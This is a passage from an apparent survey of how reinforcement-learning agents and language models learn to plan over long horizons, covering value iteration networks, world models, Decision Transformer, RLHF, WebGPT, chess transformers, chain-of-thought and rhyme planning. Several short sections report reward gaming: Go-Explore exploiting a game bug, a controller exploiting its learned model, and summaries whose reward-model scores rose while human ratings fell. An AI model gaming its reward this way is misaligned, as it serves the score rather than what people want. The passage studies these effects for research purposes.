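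Hierarchy could help by shortening the chain of decisions through which credit has to pass, and by making exploration less aimless, because an agent that commits to a goal gets further than one that changes direction at every step. In 2019 Ofir Nachum and colleagues separated these benefits on simulated walking, navigation and manipulation tasks, and attributed most of the improvement to exploration. Simpler agents with exploration methods inspired by hierarchy did about as well as the hierarchical ones.

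Park and colleagues' results limit how far this conclusion extends. Their agents learned from fixed datasets, so better exploration can't explain why hierarchical methods improved the results. Their method, SHARSA, shortens the horizon of both the value estimates and the policy, and it generally achieved the best final performance. The two findings are compatible if exploration is the main difficulty in tasks of moderate length, and the length of the decision chain matters more once the data already contain good routes. But a two-level hierarchy shortens the chain only by a fixed factor, so a sufficiently long task would need more levels. Park considers how to add them simply an open problem.

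### NetHack and the search for a diamond

*NetHack* and *Minecraft* combine these difficulties with a much greater variety of situations. *NetHack* is a dungeon game with hundreds of monsters and objects. It generates a new dungeon for every game, and death is permanent. In the 2021 NetHack Challenge, symbolic programs, which followed hand-written rules, beat the neural entries by a wide margin, but no entry came close to finishing the game.

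The contest measured prior knowledge as well as foresight, so the result doesn't show that rules are better for long-term planning in general. Programmers could read about the game and write what they learned into the symbolic programs, for example when to pray or what not to eat. A network learning from rewards had to discover such facts by dying in the game.

The MineRL diamond contests, which began in 2019, limited how much experience agents could gather. To get a diamond in *Minecraft*, a player has to collect wood, make tools, use them to mine better materials, and dig deep underground with an iron pickaxe. Entrants in the first contest could use a large collection of human play, but their agents could take only 8 million steps, or less than five days of play. No entry obtained a diamond. Agent57 used nearly 10,000 times as many frames to master *Skiing*, so the contest didn't test what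 unlimited training could achieve.

Demonstrations and computation have since removed the barrier in *Minecraft*. In 2022, OpenAI trained a network to imitate players in about 70,000 hours of online video, then improved it with reinforcement learning until it could make a diamond pickaxe. In 2023, DreamerV3, an agent that trains partly in a learned world model, collected diamonds without human examples. Dividing the task into stages also helped Ishida's agent come third in a related *Minecraft* contest in 2022. It did this by recognising which actions mark the end of one stage and the start of the next.

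Progress in *NetHack* was slower. In 2024, Maciej Wołczyk and colleagues reported that a network trained first on recorded play and then by reinforcement learning had doubled the best previous score by a neural network for one type of character, to more than 10,000 points. It was still far from winning the game.

### One game, one simulator, one reward

"General" in these studies usually describes the algorithm, not the trained network. Agent57 used the same settings for all 57 games but learned each one separately, so its years of play on *Skiing* didn't help it on *Pitfall*. Better algorithms have reduced the amount of play needed. In *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), an agent called MEME scored about 218,000 points on *Asteroids* after 200 million frames, compared with Agent57's 105,000 after 90 billion. The reduction varied by game, however. On *Alien*, MEME had reached only about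 84,000 points after a billion frames, while Agent57 eventually reached 253,000.

Even 200 million frames are more than a month of play, which is easy to collect from many copies of a simulator but hard from one robot. According to Park's post, some methods that reuse old data can teach a robot dog to walk in about 20 minutes. The amount of experience needed therefore depends heavily on the task, and walking doesn't require the agent to connect an action to a reward hours later.

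The reward also has to represent what people want. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot that should fetch coffee. Rewarding it only when it reaches the machine makes the reward very rare, but rewarding it for getting closer could lead it into a dead end. In a simulated task, Go-Explore learned to put an object on a chosen shelf with a reward only for success, and the final policies were reliable in 99% of cases. A standard policy gradient method never found that reward in a billion frames. The researchers no longer had to design a detailed reward, but they still had to specify which features of the task mattered, such as the position of the gripper and whether it was holding the object.

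More effective exploration can also find unintended ways to earn points. The first version of *Go-Explore* (2019) found a little-known bug in *Montezuma's Revenge* that lets a player keep collecting treasure. Of the 57 runs that solved the first level, 51 exploited the bug in their highest-scoring sequence. More computation would only make such discoveries more likely, because these sequences solved the task well as the score defined it.

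A learned skill can be so narrow that a small change to the rules disrupts it. Salimans and Chen's agent scored 74,500 points on the ordinary game, but averaged 10,000 when they made it repeat its previous action with a probability of 25% at every frame. They report that such disturbances also lower people's scores, though less. The agent had learned a route several minutes long, but not enough about how to recover when it left that route. Go-Explore's networks coped better because they had trained with these random repeats, known as sticky actions, so more varied training can fix a weakness that its designers anticipate. But training on many mazes didn't prepare Hamrick and colleagues' Pacman agents well for a new kind of maze.

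## Could supervised and generative networks be made to plan?

An early attempt to build a network that plans also aimed to handle new mazes. Several groups tried to build such networks between 2016 and 2021, though Chollet doubted that any network could plan, however researchers trained it. The groups built a planning method into the network's layers, trained networks to copy a search, used generative models as simulated environments for practice, treated recorded play like text, and tuned language models on human ratings. Most of these systems showed some foresight, but its source varied from system to system.

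### A planning method made of image filters

Value iteration is a classical way to plan when the rules and rewards are known. It starts with a rough value for every state and repeats one update everywhere:

V(s) ← maxₐ [R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)]

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to s′, and the sum is over all possible next states. This is the Bellman equation again, with the best action chosen in each state.

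In *Value Iteration Networks*, Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016) noticed that a convolutional network, the standard design for images, can carry out this update on a map. A convolution computes a new number for each square from that square and its neighbours, using the same weights everywhere. With one set of weights per action, it computes the bracketed part of the formula for every action at once. Taking the largest result across actions at each square completes the update. Applying the same layer K times, each time to the previous output, gives K rounds of value iteration.

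For example, suppose the goal is worth 10, all other squares are worth nothing, and γ is 0.9. After one round the goal has a value of 10, after two its neighbours have 9, and after three the squares beyond them have 8.1. The temporal-difference agent in the corridor had to walk the whole route again each time to move the value back one square. A value iteration network does all K rounds before its first move, even on a map it has never seen.

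The network has to learn the rewards and the effects of moves from examples. In the main experiments, the examples were shortest routes on random maps, so the training was behaviour cloning. The network was then tested on new maps of the same size and compared with two ordinary convolutional designs.

| Map size | Value iteration network | Convolutional network | Fully convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
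| 8×8 | 99.6% | 97.9% | 97.3% |
| 16×16 | 99.3% | 87.6% | 88.3% |
| 28×28 | 97.0% | 74.2% | 76.6% |

On the largest maps, the value iteration network chose a different move from the expert 11% of the time, and the fully convolutional network did so only 9% of the time. Yet the fully convolutional network failed far more often, because its mistakes came at points that mattered. As on the path-star graphs, the average loss doesn't distinguish these mistakes from less important ones.

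Tamar and colleagues also trained networks by reinforcement learning. On 16×16 maps, the value iteration network reached the goal in 82.5% of cases and an ordinary network in 33.1%. The advantage appeared under both kinds of training, so it came mainly from the architecture. Using the same weights in every round also helped, raising success on 16×16 maps from 91.9% to 98.2% when networks were trained on a fifth of the data.

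The built-in method also limits what the network can plan. *Value Propagation Networks* (2018) points out that the learned effects of a move are the same everywhere on the grid. The network can't represent a wall as impassable, so it learned to give obstacles a negative reward. *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* (2021) found that the network often got stuck at a local maximum in its values and stopped moving. *Cognitive Mapping and Planning for Visual Navigation* (2017) calls the original design impractical for long horizons, because each round of planning covers only one step of movement.

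The benefit was smaller on tasks without maps. When the task was to find a page on a children's version of Wikipedia, the value iteration network succeeded on 1,030 of 2,000 queries that started from the root page, and a network without planning succeeded on 1,025. On 4,000 queries that started from random pages, where the network might first have to go back up the tree of categories, it succeeded on 346 and the network without planning on 304. Value iteration networks also did poorly on Guez and colleagues' Sokoban levels, probably because these networks plan over a map of places, while in Sokoban the value of a place depends on where all the boxes are.

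### A network with a notebook

*Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* (Graves, Wayne and colleagues, 2016) introduced the differentiable neural computer (DNC), a recurrent network connected to a table of numbers that it can read and write. The network can look up a row by its contents or step through rows in the order it wrote them. All these operations are smooth functions of the weights, so ordinary training can teach the network how to use the table. The DNC has no built-in planning method.

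The researchers trained the DNC on random graphs. It received the connections one at a time, then a question, and in some tasks it had ten further steps without input to work out the answer. They then tested it, without retraining, on part of the London Underground map. Given a starting station and the lines to follow for seven steps, the DNC named the whole route correctly 98.8% of the time. It found the shortest route between two stations four steps apart 55.3% of the time. Finding a route was clearly harder because it requires comparing alternatives, whereas following directions mostly requires memory.

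For the shortest-path task, an optimal planner supplied the answers during training. The network sometimes took its own next step, and the planner then worked out the best route from there. Graves and colleagues modelled this procedure on DAgger. The trained network seemed to explore outwards from both stations until the two sides met. If so, it had learned a form of search that nobody had programmed, though the foresight in its training answers came from the planner.

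They also trained a DNC by reinforcement learning to rearrange numbered blocks. Wayne and Graves (2016), in *Differentiable neural computers*, compare this to the children's game "hot or cold", because the network received points for good sequences of moves but was never shown a correct sequence. At the start of each puzzle it was given several goals, such as "block 6 below block 2", and only afterwards told which one to carry out. Just after the network stored a goal, a simple readout of its memory predicted the first move it would later make for that goal with 89% accuracy. Guessing from how common each move was gave 17%.

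Graves and colleagues concluded that the DNC had made a plan. Their experiment was an early version of the probe experiments on Sokoban agents, but it left out the most important step, which is to change the stored content and see whether the moves change with it. A readout of the first move is also weaker evidence of a plan than a readout of moves fifty steps away.

### Copying a tree search

A network can also be trained on the results of a slow search. In 2014 Xiaoxiao Guo and colleagues used a tree search to play Atari games far more slowly than real time, and trained a convolutional network to copy its choices. The network played in real time without search and scored higher than DQN on most of the games they tried. As with AlphaGo Zero, the search looked ahead and the network learned from the results.

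Guez, Weber and colleagues (2018) trained the search itself in *Learning to Search with MCTSnets*. An MCTSnet follows the stages of Monte Carlo tree search but replaces the fixed rules with small networks. One network selects which branch to follow. A second turns each new position into a list of 128 numbers, in place of the visit count and average result that ordinary search stores. A third updates these lists on the way back to the current position, and a fourth uses the final list to select a move.

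The labels came from an ordinary tree search with about 2,000 simulations per move, which solved about 92% of its 250,000 Sokoban levels. The MCTSnet had only 25 simulations per move.

| Method, with 25 simulations per move | Levels solved |
|---|---|
| Tree search with a trained value network | about 30% |
| Tree search with trained policy and value networks | about 65% |
| MCTSnet | 84% |

The first method needed about 20 times as many simulations to match the MCTSnet. A copy of the MCTSnet trained with a simulator that always returned the same position did worse, which indicates that the simulations mattered. So supervised learning can teach a network to search well when someone supplies the moves of a stronger search.

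MCTSnet used the true rules of Sokoban to simulate each move. Ordinary training couldn't teach it which branches to follow, because the choice of branch isn't a smooth function of the weights. It learned this choice through REINFORCE, with the network's confidence in the correct move as the reward. Reinforcement learning therefore had a small role in a system that otherwise learned from labels.

### Practising inside a generative model

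Instead of a simulator, a network can use a model that it has learned. In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber divided an agent into three parts and trained each separately:

1. A variational autoencoder compresses each frame of a game into a short code.
2. A recurrent network predicts a distribution over the next code, given the current code, the action and its own memory.
3. A controller receives the code and the memory and chooses an action.

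The first two parts are generative models in the usual sense. In a car-racing game, their training favours accurate predictions, regardless of whether the car stays on the road. Only the controller is trained to maximise reward. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference version, describes a controller for this game with just 867 weights, trained by an evolutionary algorithm that kept the versions that earned the most reward over a whole run. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats this split into parts with different losses as the pattern that later systems followed.

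In the racing game, the controller trained in the real game and never simulated anything. It averaged 906 points, above the 900 needed to solve the task, but only 632 when it received the code without the predictor's memory. The memory helped because it contained the information the predictor used to anticipate the next frame.

In a second game, based on *Doom*, the player dodges fireballs for as long as possible. This time the controller trained entirely inside the model, which also predicted when the player would die. The controller then played the real game without further training. Its performance there depended on temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's predictions are.

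| Temperature during practice | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |

Random play survives about 210 steps in the real game. At the lowest temperature, the controller had therefore learned to play almost perfectly in the model but had learned nothing useful for the game. It had found ways of moving that kept the model's monsters from ever firing. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes this case under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game". More randomness made such tricks unreliable, so the controller had to learn to dodge. *Dropout's Dream Land* (2021) varies the model, so the controller practises in many slightly different versions of the game.

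### PlaNet and Dreamer

*Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Danijar Hafner and colleagues, 2018) introduced PlaNet, which meets the strict definition of planning with a model that learned only to predict. The model predicts later internal states and rewards. PlaNet has no controller network, so it uses these predictions to search for a good sequence of actions each time it has to move. It samples about 1,000 sequences, predicts the total reward of each, keeps the best 100, and samples new ones similar to those. After ten rounds, it carries out the first action and starts again from the next observation.

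Dreamer, from *Dream to Control* (2019), uses a similar model but trains a policy and a value function on imagined runs, which start from states in the agent's real experience and continue with the model's predictions. Because the model is a network, training can calculate how a slight change in one action would alter the predicted rewards several steps later. REINFORCE can't do this because it treats the environment as a black box. On 20 simulated control tasks, Dreamer averaged 823 points out of 1,000 after 5 million steps, while PlaNet averaged 332. The best model-free agent in the comparison averaged 786 after 100 million steps.

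Dreamer's trained policy accounts for future outcomes, but it acts without search and so doesn't plan explicitly when it acts, while PlaNet does. In both, the reward determines which futures are preferred.

### Why imagined runs stay short

PlaNet planned 12 steps ahead and Dreamer predicted 15, although episodes lasted 1,000 simulator steps. Both repeated each action, so PlaNet's 12 steps covered 24 to 96 simulator steps and Dreamer's 15 covered 30. In 2019 Michael Janner and colleagues used even shorter runs, often a single step and never more than 25. The survey defines a short rollout as a deliberately short simulated run that starts from a state the agent has actually visited.

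The main reason is that a model's errors become part of its later inputs, much as in behaviour cloning. Suppose each prediction adds an error of size δ and multiplies the existing error by g. After n steps the total is

δ · (gⁿ − 1) / (g − 1)

With g = 1.1, the total error is about 32δ after 15 steps and about 1,160δ after 50. With g = 0.9, it never exceeds 10δ, however many steps are predicted. For a pendulum that friction brings to rest, g is below 1, so long predictions can work, but for a robot that is about to lose its balance, g is above 1.

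Choosing among predictions makes the problem worse. If 1,000 sequences of actions are equally good, and the model's estimate of each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking sequence will seem about 3.2 better than it is. A planner therefore tends to pick plans whose value the model overestimates, as happened in the *Doom* experiment at low temperature.

Dreamer can use short imagined runs because its value function estimates the rewards that come after the last step, as AlphaGo's value network did for the rest of a game. When the researchers removed the value function, performance depended much more on the length of the runs. PlaNet had no value function, so its planning left out any rewards beyond 12 steps.

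The practice runs in *Doom* were an exception, lasting up to 2,100 steps. The controller only needed realistic fireballs to dodge, so the model's thousandth frame didn't have to match what would have happened in a particular game. A planner choosing its next move needs accurate predictions about its current situation, and that accuracy is much harder to maintain.

### Jumping over the steps in between

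A model can also avoid long chains of predictions by predicting a distant state directly. In *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models*, Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues (2026) plan with a collection of existing policies, such as policies for reaching different places. Their model predicts where an agent will be if it follows one of these policies and stops with probability 1 − γ at each step. With γ = 0.99, each prediction jumps 100 steps ahead on average, so a plan of three jumps covers about 300 steps with three predictions instead of 300.

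To compare plans, the agent samples a chain of future states, one for each policy in the plan. It then adds up the rewards of those states, with weights that depend on how long it expects to follow each policy. It can compare plans for a new task without more training if it knows the reward. On long navigation and manipulation tasks, this method scored on average three times as high as planning single actions with a one-step model.

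Errors remain because the model learns long jumps partly from its own shorter predictions, much as temporal-difference learning passes values back, so an error in a short jump can make a long one wrong too. Farebrother and colleagues added a training term that makes predictions over different distances agree, which improved the long ones. The method also needs useful policies to begin with, because a plan can only use what those policies can already do. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) still lists compounding prediction errors among the field's open challenges. It also warns that a video generator may produce realistic futures but be unreliable for control if it loses track of hidden facts or the effects of actions.

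### Recorded play as text

In 2021 two groups of researchers asked whether the method behind language models could replace most of this machinery. A recorded run is a sequence of states, actions and rewards, so a transformer can learn to continue it as it would a sentence. Both groups trained their systems on fixed collections of recorded runs, some by poor players, without any interaction with the environment.

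The Trajectory Transformer, by Michael Janner, Qiyang Li and Sergey Levine, turns every number in a state, action or reward into a token and predicts the tokens one after another. To choose an action, a program extends several partial runs by beam search, keeping those with the highest predicted return instead of the most probable ones. The predicted return is the rewards predicted so far plus an estimate of the rest. The program then takes the first action of the best run and plans again.

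The same generative model could therefore imitate or plan, depending on which continuations the search kept. If it kept the most probable ones, the agent behaved like the players in the data, including the bad players. To plan, the search instead kept the continuations with the highest return, so the agent chose the better actions among those that were plausible given the data. The foresight came from adding the search and the recorded rewards to the transformer's predictions.

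Decision Transformer, by Lili Chen, Kevin Lu and colleagues, does not use search. Each step in its training data lists the return, which is the total reward the player collected from that step to the end of the run, followed by the state and the action. The network learns to predict the action. To use the network, the user sets a high target return at the start, and the program subtracts each reward as it arrives. If the target is 100 and the first action earns 3, the program lowers the target to 97.

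On nine standard datasets of simulated walking and running, where 0 is random play and 100 is an expert, the average scores were:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 51.9 |
| Decision Transformer | 74.7 |
| CQL, a conventional method based on value estimates | 77.6 |
| Trajectory Transformer | 78.9 |

Chen and colleagues had reported 63.9 for CQL, which made their method look clearly better. With the later figure, the sequence models about matched the best conventional methods. The Trajectory Transformer could also take several seconds to choose an action.

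Decision Transformer took only the last 20 steps as input in these tasks, but the number at the start of each step covered the reward over the rest of the run, up to 1,000 steps, so the labels supplied the long-horizon information. In one experiment, an agent had to pick up a key in one room, cross a second, and open a door in a third, where it received the only reward. After training on 10,000 random runs, Decision Transformer opened the door 94.6% of the time. CQL, which had to pass the reward back through value estimates, opened it 13.3% of the time. But behaviour cloning that used only the successful runs reached 95.1%, so Decision Transformer was doing much the same thing as imitation weighted by return.

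### Asking for a lucky result

Conditioning on return can fail because it copies the runs that went well, even if they went well by chance. Keiran Paster, Sheila McIlraith and Jimmy Ba showed this in 2022, as did David Brandfonbrener and colleagues in separate work that year.

Suppose an agent has two actions. The safe one always earns 5 points. The gamble earns 10 points with a probability of 20% and otherwise nothing, so it is worth 2 on average. The training data contain 1,000 runs, half with each action:

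| Action | Earned 10 | Earned 5 | Earned 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| Gamble | 100 | 0 | 400 |

If the user asks for 10 points, every matching run in the data contains the gamble, so the network gambles every time and earns an average of 2. This happens even though the network has learned the data perfectly, because it predicts the action players took when they earned 10 rather than the action that earns the most on average. More data or a larger network would only make it more certain to gamble. A network trained with the policy gradient would choose the safe action, because that method weighs each action by all the returns that followed it.

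In this example, the user could simply ask for a return of 5. In a long game with many chance events, no single request may work, because the return depends on both the player's choices and luck at every step. The problem did not show up in the walking simulators, where the same action in the same state always has the same result. Paster and colleagues proposed grouping runs so that a run's group does not depend on luck, and conditioning on the group's average return. Beam search has a related weakness. If it selects chance outcomes as well as actions, it can produce a plan that relies on winning the gamble.

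### One score for a whole answer

Language models received a reward of their own in these years. In 2020 Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarise posts from the website Reddit. People compared pairs of summaries, and a second network, called a reward model, learned to give the preferred summary a higher score. It treats the difference between two scores as the strength of the preference. If they are 2 and 1, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model to raise

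r(x, y) − β · log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where r is the reward model's score for summary y of post x, π is the model in training, and π₀ is the model before it. The second term penalises summaries that the original model would have found unlikely. Without enough of this penalty, the scores kept rising while people's opinions of the summaries fell.

People preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, even when the model had only 1.3 billion weights. They preferred summaries from a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate, 43% of the time. Reinforcement learning brought a large gain, but the task involved little planning over time. The whole summary received one score, and then the episode ended. No reader replied, and nothing the model wrote affected the next post. Researchers call such a task a bandit, after the slot machine, because it consists of one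 choice and one payoff. In 2022, OpenAI used that word to describe the training of InstructGPT, a later model of the same kind.

The task does have steps if each token counts as an action, and the final score affects the training of early words too, as in Ranzato and colleagues' method. But a summary was only a few dozen tokens long, and adding a token doesn't affect the world in uncertain ways. The training encouraged looking ahead only as far as the end of the summary.

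### WebGPT

WebGPT, which Reiichiro Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI presented in December 2021, comes closer to handling a long-horizon task. It was a version of GPT-3 that answered questions using a text-only web browser. It could issue commands such as searching, following a link, scrolling and saving a quotation, and it wrote its answer only after it had finished browsing. A poor early search could therefore leave it without a good source many commands later.

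The model first learned to look things up from about 6,000 human demonstrations. The researchers then trained a reward model on comparisons between complete answers. In one approach, they used reinforcement learning to raise the reward model's score for the final answer. In the other, a model trained only on the demonstrations browsed and answered the same question 64 times, and the answer with the highest score was returned.

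People preferred the answers of the model trained with reinforcement learning to those of the plain imitation model 58% of the time. They preferred the best of 64 attempts by the imitation model 68% of the time, and adding reinforcement learning to that gave little further benefit. The strongest version thus learned to browse by imitating people and improved on them through a simple search, which picked the attempt with the highest learned score. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

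Whether choosing the best of 64 attempts is planning depends on what counts as acting. The program compares complete attempts before the user sees anything, but it has already carried all of them out. This works for reading web pages, where a discarded session uses only computing time, but not for sending emails or moving boxes in a warehouse, where an agent would need a model to predict the results of the 63 attempts it didn't choose.

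## Was the obstacle the architecture, the objective, the data or the scale?

WebGPT learned from people's browsing, received one score per answer and could make 64 attempts, so its results don't show how much each of these contributed. Most comparisons between the networks of 2021 and later ones have the same problem. The later networks are larger, have trained on more text, often learn from rewards, and write out their reasoning. The best evidence of what held the earlier networks back comes from a few experiments that changed only one or two of these things at a time.

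### Labels that contain a search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained ordinary transformers with supervised learning but took the labels from Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine. They collected 10 million games that people had played on Lichess, and Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. Their largest transformer, with 270 million weights, learned to predict these estimates. It plays by scoring every legal move and choosing the best, without simulating what might follow.

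It reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on Lichess. The researchers also ran a tournament between programs and tested each one on 10,000 puzzles, counting a solution only if every move was right.

| Program | Searches while playing | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained on Stockfish's estimates | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
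| AlphaZero, value network only | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, value network only | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

The transformer can't have memorised the puzzles, because only 1.33% of the starting positions were in its training data. So neither the transformer design nor supervised learning ruled out far-sighted play. The foresight came from the labels, which Stockfish produced by searching ahead. Producing them all would have taken a single copy of the engine about 24 years. AlphaZero's value network had a lower rating, but this doesn't show that supervision is the better method, because that network learned from its own games and had only about a tenth as many weights.

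The amount of labelling mattered too. In tests with a smaller transformer, a version trained to predict the value of every legal move solved 83.3% of the puzzles, while one trained to copy only Stockfish's best move solved 65.7%. But each position has about 30 legal moves and only one best move, so the first version had about 30 times as many training examples. When Ruoss and colleagues gave both versions the same number of examples, most of the difference disappeared.

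The transformer's weaknesses also come partly from its labels and inputs. Stockfish's estimate was 100% whenever it found a forced checkmate, whether that took three moves or ten. In a winning position, the transformer might therefore start one winning plan, switch to another on the next move, and end up with a draw. For the games on Lichess, the researchers let Stockfish choose among the best moves in such positions. The transformer also didn't receive the earlier moves of the game, so it couldn't tell when a position was about to occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw.

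Against other programs on Lichess, its rating was only 2299. The researchers suggest that people resign lost games, whereas programs play on, that the ratings of people and programs may not be comparable, and that its occasional tactical mistakes hurt it more against programs. They don't know whether a larger network would close the remaining gap to Stockfish.

### Computation before the answer

The chess transformer chooses a move after one pass through 16 layers, and each layer needs the output of the one before. A task that needs 100 steps in strict order may not fit in one pass. Ruoss and colleagues tested depth by changing the number of layers while keeping the number of weights the same. The share of puzzles solved was 54.7% with 2 layers, 79.5% with 8, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. Depth helped up to a point, although networks with 4 layers did worse than those with 2.

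A language model can get around this limit by writing. Each token it produces goes back in at the first layer, so the model can build on a result from its last layer. If a 16-layer model writes 50 tokens of reasoning before its answer, information can pass through all 16 layers about 50 more times. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in 2023 that without written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can't solve some simple sequential problems once the input is long enough, assuming a widely believed conjecture about computational complexity. They also showed that with enough written steps, there are weights that let a transformer solve any problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, though they didn't show that training would find those weights.

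In 2022, Wei and colleagues tested this without changing the model's weights. They gave Google's PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights, a few worked examples in the prompt. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 17.9% to 56.9% when the examples included intermediate steps. They also had models write a row of dots instead of the steps, which barely helped. Dots allow more parallel computation but, unlike written steps, don't carry a result back to the first layer. Smaller models gained little from written steps, so the method also depended on scale.

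Part of the obstacle before 2022 was that people usually asked models for the answer straight away. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) mentions an argument from Subbarao Kambhampati and others that a system which spends the same time on every token can't be reasoning in a principled way. This is a reasonable objection to a model that must answer in one token, but it is much weaker against a model that can vary how many tokens it writes before answering.

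In *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, Men, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested written steps during training. They trained small transformers from random weights on an invented crafting game, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. The model receives a list of materials, some useless, and must combine them in the right order to make a target item. One version learned to output only the next action. The other first wrote out which recipe would produce the target, which ingredients were missing, and how to make those.

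On tasks of one to five steps, average success was 89.5% without the written reasoning and 98.9% with it. The gain was 39.3 percentage points on tasks of six to eight steps and 45.8 points on longer ones. The written reasoning also spelled out the recipes during training, while the other version had to infer them from the actions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of computation. The version without written reasoning learned faster at first, then levelled off at a lower score.

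### A few long examples

Text collections contain many short procedures but few records of someone carrying out a long task from beginning to end. Men and colleagues therefore asked whether a model that knows each step can combine them. They varied the training examples and kept the number of training steps the same. The model attempted each task eight times, and the table gives the share of long tasks (nine or more steps) that it solved at least once.

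| Training examples | Long tasks solved |
|---|---|
| All short ones | 0% |
| All short and middle ones | 2.71% |
| All short and middle ones, 5% of the long ones | 11.46% |
| All short and middle ones, 50% of the long ones | 78.54% |

Training on all the middle-length examples raised the score from 0% to 2.71%, and a small further addition raised it to 11.46%. The researchers emphasise the full rise from 0%, but the still large rise from 2.71% is a fairer measure of the addition's effect.

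The 5% figure is less certain because of another result. With those few long examples added, average success on middle-length tasks fell from 87.66% to 41.59%, then recovered to 88.07% with half the long examples. There is no obvious reason why a few long examples should do so much harm, so some of these differences may be due to chance variation between training runs. The result for half the long examples is still large enough to be convincing. Architecture, objective and model size were the same throughout, so missing data alone can make a model fail at long tasks.

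Bad examples hurt the model as much as missing ones. The researchers mixed careful solutions with careless ones, in which the player picked materials without working out what was needed. When there were twice as many careless solutions as careful ones, the model solved none of the long tasks.

### Rewards for the final answer

DeepSeek's January 2025 report on R1 describes one of the clearest public tests of whether the objective was the obstacle. R1-Zero started from the weights of an existing language model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and trained without worked solutions to copy. It wrote several answers to each question, and a program rewarded correct results and adherence to a simple format. Training then made the tokens of above-average answers more likely. This algorithm, GRPO, is a policy gradient method whose baseline is the average reward for each question's group of answers.

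R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% with a single attempt per question. The architecture, the number of weights and the pre-training data stayed the same. But the answers also grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens, so the gain came from the reward and the extra computation together. The reward led the model to use that computation, since no one had specified how long its reasoning should be.

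A smaller model could then learn much of this ability by imitation. DeepSeek trained a model with 32 billion weights to copy solutions written by R1, and it scored 72.6% on the same competition. A model of the same size trained directly with reinforcement learning scored only 47.0%. As with Stockfish's estimates, the smaller model could learn from labels because another system had already done the computation needed to find them.

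Competition mathematics has no opponent and no irreversible moves, so it tests planning only indirectly. The crafting game tests it more directly, and its results show when a reward for the final outcome fails. Men and colleagues applied GRPO to models trained on different mixtures of careful and careless solutions. For comparison, they used on-policy distillation, in which a stronger teacher model gives its probabilities for every token of the student's attempts. This is close to DAgger, with the teacher model as the expert. The scores below are average success across short, medium and long tasks.

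| Careful and careless solutions | Before | GRPO on short tasks | GRPO on long tasks | Teacher on long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful only | 79.3% | 79.4% | 79.2% | 78.2% |
| Equal numbers | 26.1% | 36.2% | 38.5% | 41.3% |
| Twice as many careless | 15.2% | 22.6% | 13.6% | 33.8% |

With good data, the reward had nothing left to improve. With an even mixture of good and careless data, it helped a lot, mostly by making the model use the careful method it had already seen. With mostly careless data, rewards on long tasks did slight harm. That model had never solved a long task, and when every attempt in a group fails, each attempt's reward equals the group's average, so the update is zero. The agent that chose by coin toss in the corridor had the same problem. A teacher avoids it by giving feedback on every token, but this requires a good teacher to begin with.

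How well an outcome reward works therefore depends on earlier training. A language model that already solves a problem sometimes can learn from the reward to solve it more often. Before 2022, few models solved long problems often enough for this to work, which may be one reason the method spread so late.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Scale could also have made a difference without a change of objective, if larger models learn more lookahead from the same next-token loss. Rhyme is a convenient test of lookahead, because a good second line has to prepare for its last word. In an example Anthropic published in 2025 from its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, the first line ended with someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and the model's second line ended with "a starving rabbit". The model's internal activity already represented "rabbit" at the line break, before it had written any of the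 second line.

When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". When they inserted "green" or "rabbit" into 25 other poems, the line ended in the inserted word 70% of the time, and the earlier words changed to suit it. This is causal evidence of a plan several words long. But it comes from one model whose training isn't public, so we can't tell from it whether scale, data or later training produced the plan.

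Maar and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. They calculated the average difference in activity between lines ending in one sound and lines ending in another, for example "-ing" and "-ight", and added it to the model's activity at the end of a first line. Most models then rhymed with the new sound about as often as they normally produced a rhyme. The words before the rhyme also changed. Gemma 2 9B wrote "where true joy will sing" without steering and "bathed in a golden light" when steered towards "-ight".

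They also removed the first line and asked each model again for the last word of the second. The models produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in that line had been leading up to it. Models with 1 billion weights showed some of this effect, including ones that had received only next-token training. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those tuned to follow instructions.

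Hanna and Ameisen reached a more cautious conclusion about the Qwen-3 models, which range from 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights in their main study. Steering could change the rhyme in the larger models. But when the researchers steered a model towards a new rhyme, it produced that rhyme about equally often whether the line so far had been written with or without steering, so the steered words hadn't prepared for the rhyme any better than the unsteered ones. The models did prepare for shorter phrases, such as "in the night", but only in a small minority of couplets.

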